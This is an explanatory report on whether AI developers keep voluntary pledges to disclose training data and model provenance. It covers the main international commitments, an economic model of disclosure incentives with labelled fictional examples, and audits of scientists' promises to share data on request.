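# Whether AI developers keep voluntary pledges to disclose training data and model provenance

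## What AI developers promise to disclose

An AI model such as the one behind ChatGPT learns from large amounts of text, images and other material. The company that builds the model chooses this material and, for the most part, decides how much to disclose about it. Authors and publishers want to know whether the company copied their work, and private individuals want to know whether it used their personal details. Researchers want to know whether the questions on an exam that a model passed were in its training data. Since 2023, governments have pressed developers to publish more. The European Union and California have passed disclosure laws, while other governments have relied mostly on voluntary pledges, which are public promises that no law enforces.

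The best-known pledges contain very little about training data, although someone who reads the words "transparency" and "provenance" in a government announcement could easily expect more.

### Training data and the three kinds of provenance

Training data is the material a model learns from. A developer may gather it from the open web, buy it under licence, pay people to write or label it, or generate it with another model. Data provenance is narrower and covers where a dataset came from, how it was collected and under what licence. A developer can disclose one without the other. For example, a developer that says "we trained on books" has described its training data but not whether it bought the books or downloaded them from a pirate site.

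Developers often make a new model by further training an existing one, known as a base model. Model provenance is the record of which earlier models a developer built on and how the developer changed them. This record also matters for disclosing training data, because the new model keeps much of what the base model learned. For example, a company that further trains somebody else's model on a few thousand legal documents could describe those documents fully and still leave out nearly all the data that shaped its product.

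Most pledges that contain the word "provenance" are about content provenance, which means marks showing that an AI system made a particular image, sound or text. This is different from model provenance. Some of these marks are watermarks, which are signals hidden in the picture or recording itself, and others are signed labels attached to the file. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) says the company adds signed labels to images and videos from its generators, with details of how and when its platform made or altered them. These labels show where a picture came from, but not whether OpenAI used a particular photographer's work to train the generator.

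### How much a disclosure can reveal

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosures about training data into five levels by what the developer hands over. To see how the levels differ, suppose that a fictional publisher, Harrow Lane Press, owns the rights to 900 novels and suspects that a developer trained a model on them.

At the lowest level of disclosure, the developer describes the dataset's size and broad sources, how it cleaned the data, and whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted work. Harrow Lane would learn that the data included books, some of them in copyright, but not whether any came from its own list.

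The next level is a description of the supply chain, which covers who collected the data, when and from whom, under which licences, and who labelled it and for what pay. Its usefulness depends on the detail. Harrow Lane knows it never sold a licence, but it would learn little more from a description such as "licensed and publicly available books". If the developer named the collection it had used, the publisher could search that collection's catalogue for its titles and might find out in an afternoon whether its books were included.

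Membership queries go further by letting an outsider submit a document and have the developer answer whether it was in the training data. Harrow Lane could submit each of its 900 novels. Shen and colleagues treat this as the minimum disclosure that would assure a rights holder of copyright protection, and they point out that no current policy requires it. But a page of a novel may be in the data only because a reviewer quoted it, so someone has to decide how long and how exact a match must be to count.

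The next level in the scheme is a sample of the data, which would be little help to Harrow Lane. If the dataset held a billion documents and the developer released a random 100,000, each document would have one chance in 10,000 of appearing. Even if all 900 novels were in the dataset, the chance of finding at least one in the sample would be only about 9 per cent. The same sample would be far more useful to an auditor checking whether the data fairly represented some part of the population. The levels are ranked by how much of the data the developer releases, which is not quite the same as how useful the disclosure is to a given person.

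With full access, Harrow Lane could search the whole dataset and count the copies of each book, but it would still have to trust that the developer had handed over everything. Shen and colleagues distinguish checking whether the disclosed data went into the model from checking whether anything is missing. Outsiders can do the first by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the disclosed text and to other text. The second is much harder, because a checker has to know what to look for.

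The two descriptive levels are even harder to check. Questioning a model cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data or what the labellers earned. A model's failure to recite a novel also does not prove that the novel was absent from its training data, since a model can memorise a text without readily reproducing it.

All five levels concern data, and none covers model provenance. A developer could truthfully answer no to Harrow Lane 900 times and still have built its product on a base model that another developer trained on Harrow Lane's novels.

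### What the pledges contain

Four pledges have drawn the most attention, excluding the EU's Code of Practice, which companies sign as a way to comply with a law.

The Biden administration secured the earliest of these pledges in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. None requires a description of training data, though the fifth and sixth come closest. In the sixth, the companies promised to report "model or system capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use". The reports should cover safety tests, significant limitations, effects on matters such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. In the fifth, the companies promised "robust provenance, watermarking,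 or both, for AI-generated audio or visual content". This concerns the provenance of content rather than models, and Ee and O'Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies apparently left out text. The fifth commitment also says that the mark should identify the service or model that made the content, which would give a model's name but not what it was developed from.

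Eight more companies joined in September 2023: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July 2023 version covered models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", whereas the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. On a strict reading of the July 2023 wording, a company had not promised to report on a strong model that was slightly behind a rival's. Wang and colleagues, who later scored the sixteen signatories, also found that nobody had set up a mechanism to monitor them.

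The G7 governments went a little further in the same year. Their *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* states that developers "should seek to enable traceability, in relation to datasets, processes, and decisions". That is close to data provenance, but the sentence appears in a passage about testing for risk, which calls for technical documentation and does not mention publishing it. The code's examples of what a public transparency report should contain do not include training data. Its passage on data quality says that appropriate measures "could include transparency", which is not a commitment. A separate action covers watermarks and other content provenance.

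The Hiroshima code had no signing ceremony. The governments wrote that organisations "may endorse" it, and some companies did so on their own websites, as in Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*. The governments also promised monitoring tools and assigned that work to the OECD, an intergovernmental body that produces economic statistics and policy standards. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* opened in February 2025 and received 25 company reports in its first round. A revised version followed in May 2026, and the OECD (2026) listed more than fifty organisations that had pledged to use it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Cohere all had new reports on the OECD site by October.

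The original questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, includes a question on whether the organisation provides information about the sources of its training data, "as appropriate". OpenAI replied in April 2025 that its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models, give general information, and that it keeps this "at a high level" because of trade secrets. A company can therefore participate fully and answer the question honestly while disclosing very little.

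Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, Secretariat staff confirm that an organisation making a submission is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The OECD may delist an organisation found to have given inaccurate information, but it has assigned nobody to look for inaccuracies.

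Canada's code is the only one of the four that explicitly promises to describe training data to the public. The code, which the Government of Canada (2023) published that September, commits signatories to "publish a description of the types of training data used to develop the system". This commitment applies only to developers of systems available for public use. It covers part of the lowest level described by Shen and colleagues. A developer could meet it with the words "text, images and computer code", so Harrow Lane would probably find no mention of books.

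The 46 signatories of Canada's voluntary code include a bank, a credit-card company and Quebec's regulator of real-estate brokers, which are not known mainly as builders of general-purpose models. Cohere, IBM and Salesforce signed, but OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon did not. The Government of Canada's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* lists ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as good examples of the systems the code was for, but none of the companies behind them signed.

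Officials also described the code as an interim measure until regulations could be made under a planned Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That bill died when Parliament was prorogued before the 2025 election, according to MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*. The code has no mechanism for checking whether signatories comply.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 have the strongest list of signatories but are the least concerned with training data. All seven of the first White House signatories joined, as did Cohere, IBM, G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai were added in February 2025. Cohere and IBM are the only companies on all three of the White House, Canadian and Seoul lists. The text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments,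 AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is about severe risks. Companies agreed to assess these risks, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of these commitments. They made an exception for information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company decides for itself what is disproportionate.

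The Seoul text mentions training as a stage at which companies should assess risk "as appropriate". Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, addresses the question that phrase leaves open. The companies promised nothing about what went into the training. The governments did not appoint anyone to check whether companies kept their promises. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, chose to track the one promise with a deadline, which was to publish a safety framework. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published one.

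According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments in December 2024 that closely resemble the Seoul text and include a promise to be transparent about what their models can and cannot do.

None of the four texts obliges a developer to name the base model behind a product.

### Five tests of a disclosure

A disclosure can fail in several ways, and an auditor who looks for only one of them will miss the rest.

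The simplest test of disclosure is whether the developer has published anything for the model in question. Developers fail this test even under binding EU law. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that training-data summaries are missing for 46 models.

A person must also be able to find a disclosure by starting from the developer's website, without already knowing the address. A document buried several pages deep is of little use to a publisher with 900 titles to protect and dozens of developers to look up.

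A disclosure is complete if it covers everything the developer promised to disclose, however little that was. One sentence on data types may be a complete disclosure under the Canadian code, and Harrow Lane's disappointment with it would not be evidence that the developer broke its promise. Vague promises are therefore easy to keep, so a high rate of compliance with them is weak evidence of openness.

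The truth of a disclosure is harder to check than its existence or completeness. A checker needs access to the data, a leak, a court order, or a technical method of inferring from the model what went into it. Under the Hiroshima arrangement, the Secretariat's staff can confirm that a report exists and that it is complete in the limited sense that every question has an answer, but they rely on the company's own statement that the contents are accurate.

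The last test is whether the disclosure stays available, either unaltered or with its changes marked. In March 2025 the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had removed the 2023 White House commitments from its transparency page, as OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported. People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025) reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, responded that the company still intended to honour them. The signatories had said in 2023 that they intended the commitments to remain in effect until regulation on the same issues came into force. After the removal, anyone who wanted to hold Anthropic to that had to find the text elsewhere, for instance on the archived Biden White House website.

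## Why a disclosure promise may be kept or broken

Economists have mostly studied disclosure in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do. Their best-known result is that a seller who can prove the facts will publish them without any promise or law, but this depends on conditions that the market for AI models mostly does not meet. If the result held for AI, developers with carefully sourced training data would describe it unprompted, buyers would be suspicious of developers who did not, and governments would not need pledges.

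### The unravelling argument

In a hypothetical market, four companies sell similar models whose training data is 80, 60, 40 and 20 per cent licensed. Buyers prefer licensed data but cannot see these figures. If all four stay silent, buyers assume the average of 50 per cent. The companies at 80 and 60 are above that, so they publish proof. Buyers then know that the two silent companies average 30 per cent, which gives the company at 40 a reason to publish as well. Only the company at 20 stays silent, and buyers can infer its figure. Economists call this process unravelling.

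Milgrom (1981) proved in *Good News and Bad News* that a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product, but cannot lie, does best to disclose everything, because the buyer assumes that whatever he withholds is unfavourable. Milgrom calls this attitude "extreme skepticism". Sanford Grossman published essentially the same argument that year.

For this to work, the buyer must be able to verify both the facts the salesman reports and his statement that there is nothing else to report. Outsiders have no general way to verify such a statement about training data. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts, in which case the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A developer writing a one-page statement about its data can do the same.

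Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the result. Several of them fail for training data.

One assumption is that disclosure costs nothing. When it does have a cost, only sellers above some level of quality find it worthwhile. Describing a dataset takes little work, but the description may show rivals what data to collect and copyright owners whom to sue.

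Buyers must also agree on what counts as higher quality. Training on a large collection of novels might attract one customer because the model writes better prose, and repel another because the model looks like a product of mass copying. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when products have several attributes and buyers differ, a firm may stay silent even if disclosure is free and its product is good, because better-informed buyers can push firms into a price war that both good and bad firms would rather avoid.

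The pressure to disclose also depends on whether buyers care about training data and are suspicious enough of developers that stay silent. Harrow Lane Press, the fictional publisher with 900 novels, is not a customer of the developer it suspects, so it cannot punish silence by taking its business elsewhere. Someone who pays for a chatbot to draft emails may never think about training data. Even where the stakes for buyers are high, unravelling often stops partway. Dranove and Jin cite a study of American health maintenance organisations, a type of health insurer, in which only about half volunteered quality data through the national accrediting body. Some collected and submitted the data but told the accreditor not to publish it under their names, so the cost of producing it cannot explain their silence.

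A developer that has gathered billions of web pages may not know how much personal information they contain, although sellers are supposed to know the quality of what they sell. A developer that does know can pretend otherwise. A duty to disclose can also discourage sellers from finding out. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish all of them. Similarly, a developer that must report personal information in its data has a reason not to search hard for it.

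A developer may also stay silent because disclosure could hurt the whole industry. According to Dranove and Jin, all cigarette manufacturers were reluctant to disclose long-term harm, even if some cigarettes were less harmful than others, because the news would have reduced demand for all cigarettes. Similarly, if nearly every capable model was trained on material copied without permission, the developer that used the least may gain little by disclosing its training data.

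A company can also improve its reputation by making a pledge it doesn't keep. Dranove and Jin describe Benjamin Edelman's 2006 study of TRUSTe, an organisation that certified websites as trustworthy. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones, which Edelman attributed to TRUSTe issuing certificates without much checking. Companies could abuse an unmonitored disclosure pledge in the same way.

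### A condition for full disclosure

Four quantities capture most of these obstacles. G is the reputational gain from full disclosure. P is the expected penalty for silence, meaning the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that somebody imposes it. R is the cost of informing rivals. L is the added legal risk, meaning the extra chance of losing a lawsuit multiplied by the loss. A developer that considers only its own interests discloses fully when

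G + P > R + L

Pellam Labs is a fictional developer, and all its figures here are invented. Fully disclosing its training data would bring $2 million in goodwill and cost $5 million in lost advantage over rivals. It would also raise by 4 percentage points the chance that copyright owners win $500 million from the company in court or in a settlement, an expected loss of $20 million. R and L therefore total $25 million, or $23 million net of goodwill, so Pellam will disclose fully only if the expected penalty for silence exceeds $23 million.

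| Penalty for silence | Chance of penalty | P | G + P | R + L | Full disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (voluntary pledge) | n/a | $0 | $2m | $25m | No |
| $1m fine (weak) | 10% | $0.1m | $2.1m | $25m | No |
| $200m fine, rarely imposed | 5% | $10m | $12m | $25m | No |
| $200m fine (strong) | 25% | $50m | $52m | $25m | Yes |

Pellam would withhold the full account even if the $1 million fine were certain. The $200 million fine would make disclosure worthwhile if the chance of being fined exceeded 11.5 per cent. Actual penalties also vary widely. EU fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, while California's civil penalties are at most $2,500 per violation. Shen and colleagues conclude that a developer may rationally break a disclosure rule, because obeying it could expose the company to heavier liability under copyright or privacy law.

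Besides staying silent or disclosing fully, Pellam can publish something vague, such as "we train on publicly available and licensed data". Suppose this sentence earns $1 million in goodwill, gives rivals no useful information and adds $0.5 million of legal risk. Under a voluntary pledge, it leaves Pellam $0.5 million better off than silence, whereas full disclosure leaves it $23 million worse off. If the regulator accepts the vague sentence as compliance, the strong penalty does not change the choice, because Pellam avoids the expected $50 million penalty and comes out $50.5 million ahead of silence, compared with $27 million for full disclosure. Pellam discloses fully only if the regulator penalises vagueness as it penalises silence.

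The condition leaves out founders' convictions and staff who would resign over a broken promise, and nobody outside a company can measure the four quantities precisely. The condition is most useful for working out whether a change in the rules will make a developer more or less likely to keep its promise.

### Three gaps in disclosure law

Shen and colleagues identify three gaps between what data-transparency laws are for and what they achieve.

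The specification gap is the mismatch between a law's purpose and the information it requires. People who want to know whether a model learned from their name and likeness need membership queries, as Harrow Lane does, but the laws require only descriptions. Data disclosure cannot serve some purposes at all. A developer can correct for an unbalanced dataset by giving some examples more weight during training, so a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model.

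The enforcement gap is the difference between requiring disclosure and making companies comply. Officials have to get developers to publish, then check whether what they publish is true. Shen and colleagues cite American food labels, which regulators have rarely verified, as a warning. They want legislators to make one agency responsible, fund it properly and set penalties in proportion to the violation. They also advise against requiring statements that nobody can verify, unless the law creates a way to verify them.

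The impact gap remains even if every disclosure is specific and true. For a disclosure to change a developer's behaviour, readers have to understand it and have an alternative product to turn to, and the developer has to lose enough business. If every model that writes well learned from copyrighted text, a customer who objects has no good alternative. Shen and colleagues would therefore aim disclosures at journalists, academics and non-profits who can interpret them for everyone else. In the condition, G is close to zero for a disclosure that no reader acts on.

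### Whether mandates can work at all

Two American law professors doubt that better drafting would help. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone and reviewed the research on whether such rules work. They argue that a mandate succeeds only if legislators, disclosers and readers each do a long series of difficult things correctly. Their harshest criticism is that readers meet far more disclosures than anyone could read and often do not want to make the decisions the disclosures are supposed to improve. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, concluded that disclosure "cannot be fixed".

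Problems with disclosure in other fields apply directly to AI. When a rule required American health plans to reveal how they paid doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might affect treatment, and many described the incentives as rewards for better care. The Clery Act requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish crime statistics. A college that encourages students to report crimes records more of them, so it looks more dangerous. Similarly, a developer that searched its training data thoroughly for personal information and disclosed what it found would look worse than a rival that barely looked.

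The argument about readers applies less well here. Ben-Shahar and Schneider are mainly concerned with ordinary people facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a mortgage or an operation, whereas Harrow Lane has money at stake, staff who know its catalogue and one specific question. In *TMI?*, a review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's later book, Bubb (2015) accepts much of their evidence but rejects their presumption against disclosure, and recommends testing which disclosures work.

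*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) compares a successful disclosure scheme, Los Angeles County's restaurant grades, with state schemes for reporting hospital errors. Inspectors score each restaurant, and the owner must display an A, B or C in the window, where customers see it as they decide whether to go in. Restaurants with high grades gained revenue and C-graded ones lost it. Dranove and Jin report that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent after the grades appeared. The hospital schemes failed because errors were hard to define, patients had little choice of hospital, and often only the staff present knew an error had happened.

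Fung and colleagues concluded that disclosure works when people receive information in a form and at a time that fit how they already make decisions, and when the disclosing organisation notices their response. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) extended the comparison to eighteen policies and found that disclosure systems were more likely to weaken over time than to improve. Those that improved had organised groups of users, benefits for at least some disclosers, and content that people could understand. For training data, publishers and authors' associations could be the organised users, and developers that pay for licences could benefit from showing that they do. But a general description such as "web data" is of little use to either group.

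### The case for voluntary pledges

Governments can obtain a pledge quickly. The White House had its first signatures in July 2023, whereas the European Commission could not fine a developer for failing to publish a training-data summary until August 2026. Pledges also leave room to experiment. The OECD revised its Hiroshima reporting form after fifteen months, and no parliament had to amend a statute. A company that sells in many countries can also fill in one international form instead of a different one for each government.

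These advantages depend on what the pledge contains. Making a pledge early helps little if it leaves out training data, as the White House pledge did, and trying several formats helps only if somebody compares the results.

Economists also have an argument against mandatory disclosure. Dranove and Jin cite a 1982 result by Boyan Jovanovic that when the cost of disclosing is the only thing keeping sellers silent, a mandate produces more disclosure than is good for society. This objection is weaker for training data because much of the cost to the developer is a benefit to someone else. Rivals learn from the disclosure, and copyright owners receive damages.

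### Four predictions

Companies and scientists will keep vague promises least often. If a promise names no item, date or place, nobody can prove that they broke it, so the expected penalty is close to zero. Because a vague promise is hard to break literally, the fair test is whether the person relying on it gets what the words led them to expect.

Developers will keep a disclosure promise most often when someone checks the disclosure before granting a reward. Suppose that a developer, Pellam, cannot collect a $30 million contract until an official has read its full account of its training data and model provenance. The contract is large enough to make Pellam disclose, which takes an incentive of $23 million. A $200 million fine with a 10 per cent chance of being imposed is not, because its expected cost is only $20 million. The official only has to withhold the contract, without investigating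 or suing. But Pellam will disclose no more than the official checks for.

Developers will disclose less as their legal risk grows. If full disclosure raised Pellam's chance of losing the copyright case by 12 percentage points instead of 4, L would be $60 million, and even the strong penalty in the table would be too small to make Pellam keep its promise. The best test of this prediction is to compare one company's statements before and after a wave of lawsuits. Comparing different companies is less reliable because the largest ones face both the most lawsuits and the most pressure to be open.

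Developers' claims will become more general over time if nobody can check them. A precise claim gives rivals and litigants something to use, and it can embarrass the company if a leak later contradicts it. Readers who cannot check it have no reason to trust it more than a general one, so the developer gains nothing from being precise. If this is right, a company's later documents should replace named datasets with categories, and figures with ranges or adjectives.

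## What happened when researchers asked for promised data

Many scientific papers state that the data are available "on reasonable request" from the corresponding author, whose email address is printed in the paper. The statement doesn't specify a place, date or format, and the author decides what is reasonable. AI developers' pledges are often just as vague, but readers can test a scientist's pledge by sending an email. Researchers have done this since at least 1962, when Wolins obtained data for 24 per cent of 37 articles in psychology journals. Hussey's *Data is not available upon request* (2025) reports that Wicherts and colleagues succeeded with 25.7 per cent of 249 requests in 2006.

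### How a request audit works

An auditor finds papers whose data availability statements offer data on request and emails their authors to ask for it. After sending reminders, the auditor counts the datasets that arrive and checks whether they could be reanalysed.

The auditor's choices affect the result. When an email bounces, some auditors give up, while others search for a newer address or write to a co-author. Some explain what they want the data for, and others say only that they are studying data sharing. The length of the wait matters less. Tedersoo, Küngas and colleagues (2021), in *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines*, gave authors 60 days. Half of the datasets the team received came within 15 days, and only four arrived after the deadline.

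Savage and Vickers (2009) asked ten scientists for the data behind papers they had published in journals of the Public Library of Science (PLOS), which had a data-sharing policy. According to *Data sharing practices among authors of biomedical publications* (Gabelica, 2021), two addresses did not work, three authors did not reply, four refused and one sent the data. With only ten requests, the true rate of sharing could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

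### An audit of 1,792 offers

*Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement* (Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, 2022) describes a later, much larger audit. The team began with 3,556 articles published in January 2019 by BioMed Central, an open-access publisher. Of these, 3,416 had a data availability statement, and 42 per cent of the statements offered the data on reasonable request. The team also included articles whose authors explained why their data were not public but still offered them on request, and articles whose data belonged to a third party, for a total of 1,792. Between January and May 2021, Gabelica emailed each corresponding author and sent one reminder to those who did not answer.

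The team received 254 replies and 122 datasets. Gabelica's doctoral thesis, which gives the fuller account, reports 123 datasets, 118 of them in a format that allowed re-analysis. Seventy-seven emails bounced, and 1,461 authors never answered.

Of all 1,792 authors, 6.8 per cent sent data, or 7.1 per cent excluding the 77 whose emails bounced. Of the 254 who replied, 48 per cent sent data, but that figure measures only a requester's chance of success after getting a reply. Because requesters get no data from either silence or refusal, 6.8 per cent is the better measure of how useful the promise was to them. It is a little harsh on authors whose data belonged to a third party, since they had offered access only with the owner's permission.

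### Whether persistence or a promise helps

Other auditors did better, partly because they tried harder. Tedersoo and colleagues examined 875 papers in *Nature* and *Science*. For 310 of them, they could not fully obtain the most important data, so they wrote to the papers' authors. They named the figure or table they wanted to reproduce, said that the data were for a further study, and sent two reminders. Hussey wanted data for a real meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, on a task that psychologists use to measure automatic associations. Hussey contacted at least two authors for each of 52 articles, and offered to keep the data private and sign an agreement if they were reluctant.

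Müller, Ficco and colleagues (2026), in *A quantitative account of how limited information sharing undermines comprehensive literature syntheses*, reviewed 377 requests they had sent while pooling brain-imaging studies. The researchers they contacted had not necessarily promised anything. Most requests were for unpublished summary results, which are easier to send than raw data.

| Audit | Requests | Replied | Sent data | Sent data, among those who replied |
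|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabelica and colleagues | 1,792 | 14% | 6.8% | 48% |
| Müller and colleagues | 377 | 52% | 29% | 56% |
| Tedersoo and colleagues | 310 | 59% | 39% | 67% |
| Hussey | 52 | 83% | 27% | 33% |

Hussey got replies about 83 per cent of the articles, six times the rate in the BioMed Central audit, but obtained data for only 27 per cent, including two datasets that were already online. When researchers persist, many people who would otherwise not reply seem to refuse or to promise data they never send. All four success rates are within or close to the range of 0 to 37 per cent that Hamilton and colleagues found in a review of 13 earlier studies.

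In three audits that allow a comparison, authors who had promised data on request shared it at almost the same rate as authors who had made no such promise.

| Audit | Authors who promised data on request | Authors who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tedersoo and colleagues, nine fields | 42.3% sent data | 38.3% |
| Hussey, psychology | 3 of 18 (17%) | 8 of 31 (26%) |
| Gabelica, anaesthesiology trials | 1 of 24 (4%) | 23 of 595 (4%) |

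The anaesthesiology figures come from an earlier audit of 619 trials published between 2014 and 2016, reported in Gabelica's thesis. Hussey's groups are so small that the true rate among authors who promised data could be anywhere from 4 to 41 per cent, so these audits could have missed a modest effect. But if authors treated the statement as a commitment, the difference should have been large enough to appear in at least one audit.

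Many authors probably write a data availability statement because the journal asks for one. *Data Availability Statements of Publications in Journals* covers dentistry and oral surgery. Among 434 papers in journals that required a statement, 80 per cent offered the data on reasonable request and 6 per cent linked to a repository, an online archive where others can download data.

Sharing looks more common when researchers only ask authors whether they would share. Archer, Barks and colleagues (2025), in *Data sharing statements*, emailed 419 authors in clinical research who had offered data on request. Of the 137 who replied, 43 said they were able or willing to share and 49 attached conditions. The abstract reports that 31 per cent "ultimately provided access", but the team asked only whether and when authors could share and did not request any data. The 43 are also only 10 per cent of the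 authors emailed. In Hussey's audit, authors said they would share the data for 22 articles and did so for 14. At that rate, Archer's 43 would have provided about 27 datasets, or 6.5 per cent of the 419. This is a rough estimate from small numbers, but it is close to the 6.8 per cent from the BioMed Central audit.

### The reasons authors gave

Only 77 of 1,792 emails bounced in the BioMed Central audit, and 14 of 419 in Archer's. But emails can be delivered to an address that nobody checks. Müller and colleagues found that the odds of a reply were less than half as high when they used the address printed in the paper as when they used a different one. They note that corresponding authors are often junior researchers, who tend to move to other institutions or leave academia.

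Twelve of the authors who replied to Gabelica no longer had access to the data because they had left the institution or the project. Sixteen authors told Hussey to ask someone else, but almost none could supply a working address for that person. One author named as the contact in a data availability statement had never had the data.

Consent and ethics rules are a more serious obstacle. Fourteen authors told Gabelica that patients had not agreed to sharing or that an ethics committee forbade it. In *The gap between promise and reality*, Jamshidi-Naeini, Brown and colleagues describe authors who could not send them data because of a European Court of Justice judgment on transfers of personal data to the United States. The journal corrected the data-sharing statement. However, authors whose consent forms rule out sharing usually know this when they write the statement and should not offer the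 data.

Some authors also dropped their ethical objections when questioned. Jamshidi-Naeini and colleagues describe authors who refused to share data, citing consent and ethics approval, until the journal's editor asked for documents from their review board. The authors then consulted the board and found that they could share the data under an agreement. Tedersoo's team offered to accept anonymised data, but no author sent any. Four authors who had promised data told Hussey that ethics prevented sharing. When Hussey offered to keep the data private, three of the four either said the data were lost or stopped replying.

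Of the 65 authors who declined Tedersoo's request, 29 per cent said they had no time to search for the data, 28 per cent had lost them, and 23 per cent raised privacy or legal concerns. In the BioMed Central audit, 22 authors wanted a signed confidentiality or data-transfer agreement before sharing data. Eight of them sent data, but ten never replied after Gabelica signed and returned the agreement.

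A statement in a public journal that data are available on request is an offer to strangers, but authors could also object that the stranger asking did not intend to use the data. Gabelica's team did not plan to analyse what they received, and one author declined to prepare files for a study with no interest in the data themselves. Another wrote, "What advantage will I get from sharing?" When someone on Müller's team knew the author personally, the odds of a reply were about eight times as high. But Hussey had a use for the data and knew many of the authors, and still got data from only 3 of the 18 articles that promised them. Hussey had also published criticism of research using the task, which may have put some authors off.

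An AI developer could not easily use some of these excuses, since a company can monitor an inbox and replace staff who leave. Answering requests would still raise privacy concerns, take staff time and bring no reward.

### How quickly data disappear

Vines and colleagues (2014) estimated that the odds of a dataset still existing fall by 17 per cent for each year of the paper's age. The odds are the chance that the data exist divided by the chance that they do not, so a 90 per cent chance means odds of 9. At 17 per cent a year, the odds fall to 39 per cent of their original value after five years and 16 per cent after ten.

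How far the chance itself falls depends on the starting point. A dataset with a 90 per cent chance of existing at publication would have a 78 per cent chance after five years and a 58 per cent chance after ten. If it started with a 50 per cent chance, that would fall to 28 per cent after five years and 13 per cent after ten.

Tedersoo and colleagues estimated that data available on request decayed by 5.9 per cent a year, which they described as much slower than Vines's 17 per cent. But their figure is a fall in the share of data that authors supply, whereas Vines's is a fall in odds, so the raw figures do not show which loss is faster. Over ten years, a 5.9 per cent annual fall removes about 45 per cent of the starting share. Vines's rate removes about 35 per cent if the starting chance is 90 per cent, and 73 per cent if it is 50 per cent. Either way, an author who intends to share may have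 nothing to send after ten years, which is a reason to archive the data at publication.

### What a request audit cannot show

When an author doesn't reply, an auditor cannot tell whether the author ignored the email, never saw it, lost the data or never had any. An editor of the journal *Molecular Brain* asked for the raw data behind 41 manuscripts before publication. Gabelica recounts that authors withdrew 21 of them without providing the data, and that the editor rejected 19 of the other 20 because the data were insufficient. The editor suspected that some of the data had never existed. If the editor asked mainly about manuscripts that already looked doubtful, though, the proportion is weak evidence about papers in general.

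The data researchers receive may also be wrong or incomplete. Gabelica checked that the files were usable but did not repeat the analyses. Hussey cites a study of 12 articles with openly shared data and code, in which investigators could exactly reproduce the results of only one.

Request audits also measure how authors treat a requester who has no power over them. Authors might have answered differently if a funder deciding on their next grant had sent the email.

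### Promises to deposit data

Some authors promise to put their data in a repository, where readers can get them without the authors' help. Nuijten (2026), in *Promised Data Unavailable?*, describes a trial report that *JAMA Psychiatry* published in 2023. The researchers said they would upload a password-protected copy of the data to a university repository when the journal accepted the paper, and that the data would be available "for any purpose" after a 12-month embargo. The trial suggested that a mindfulness-based therapy might work better than standard cognitive behavioural therapy in the short term, and Nuijten and a doctoral student wanted to verify this.

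By 2025 the embargo had expired, but the data were not available. Nuijten and the student emailed the authors for nine months and received no answer. The journal said it encouraged data sharing but did not require it, and that it could not force the authors to grant the request. The authors did not keep their promise, even though it named a place, a date and a purpose. The journal does not appear to have checked whether the data had been uploaded.

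Danchev, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of data sharing*, examined clinical trials published in *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* between July 2018 and April 2020. In almost 70 per cent of the reports, the researchers said they would share data, but fewer than 1 per cent of the trials had openly available data, according to Nuijten's summary. The gap does not measure broken promises, because researchers can offer data later or only to approved applicants. Two-thirds of the 441 cardiology statements that Archer and colleagues analysed set conditions on access.

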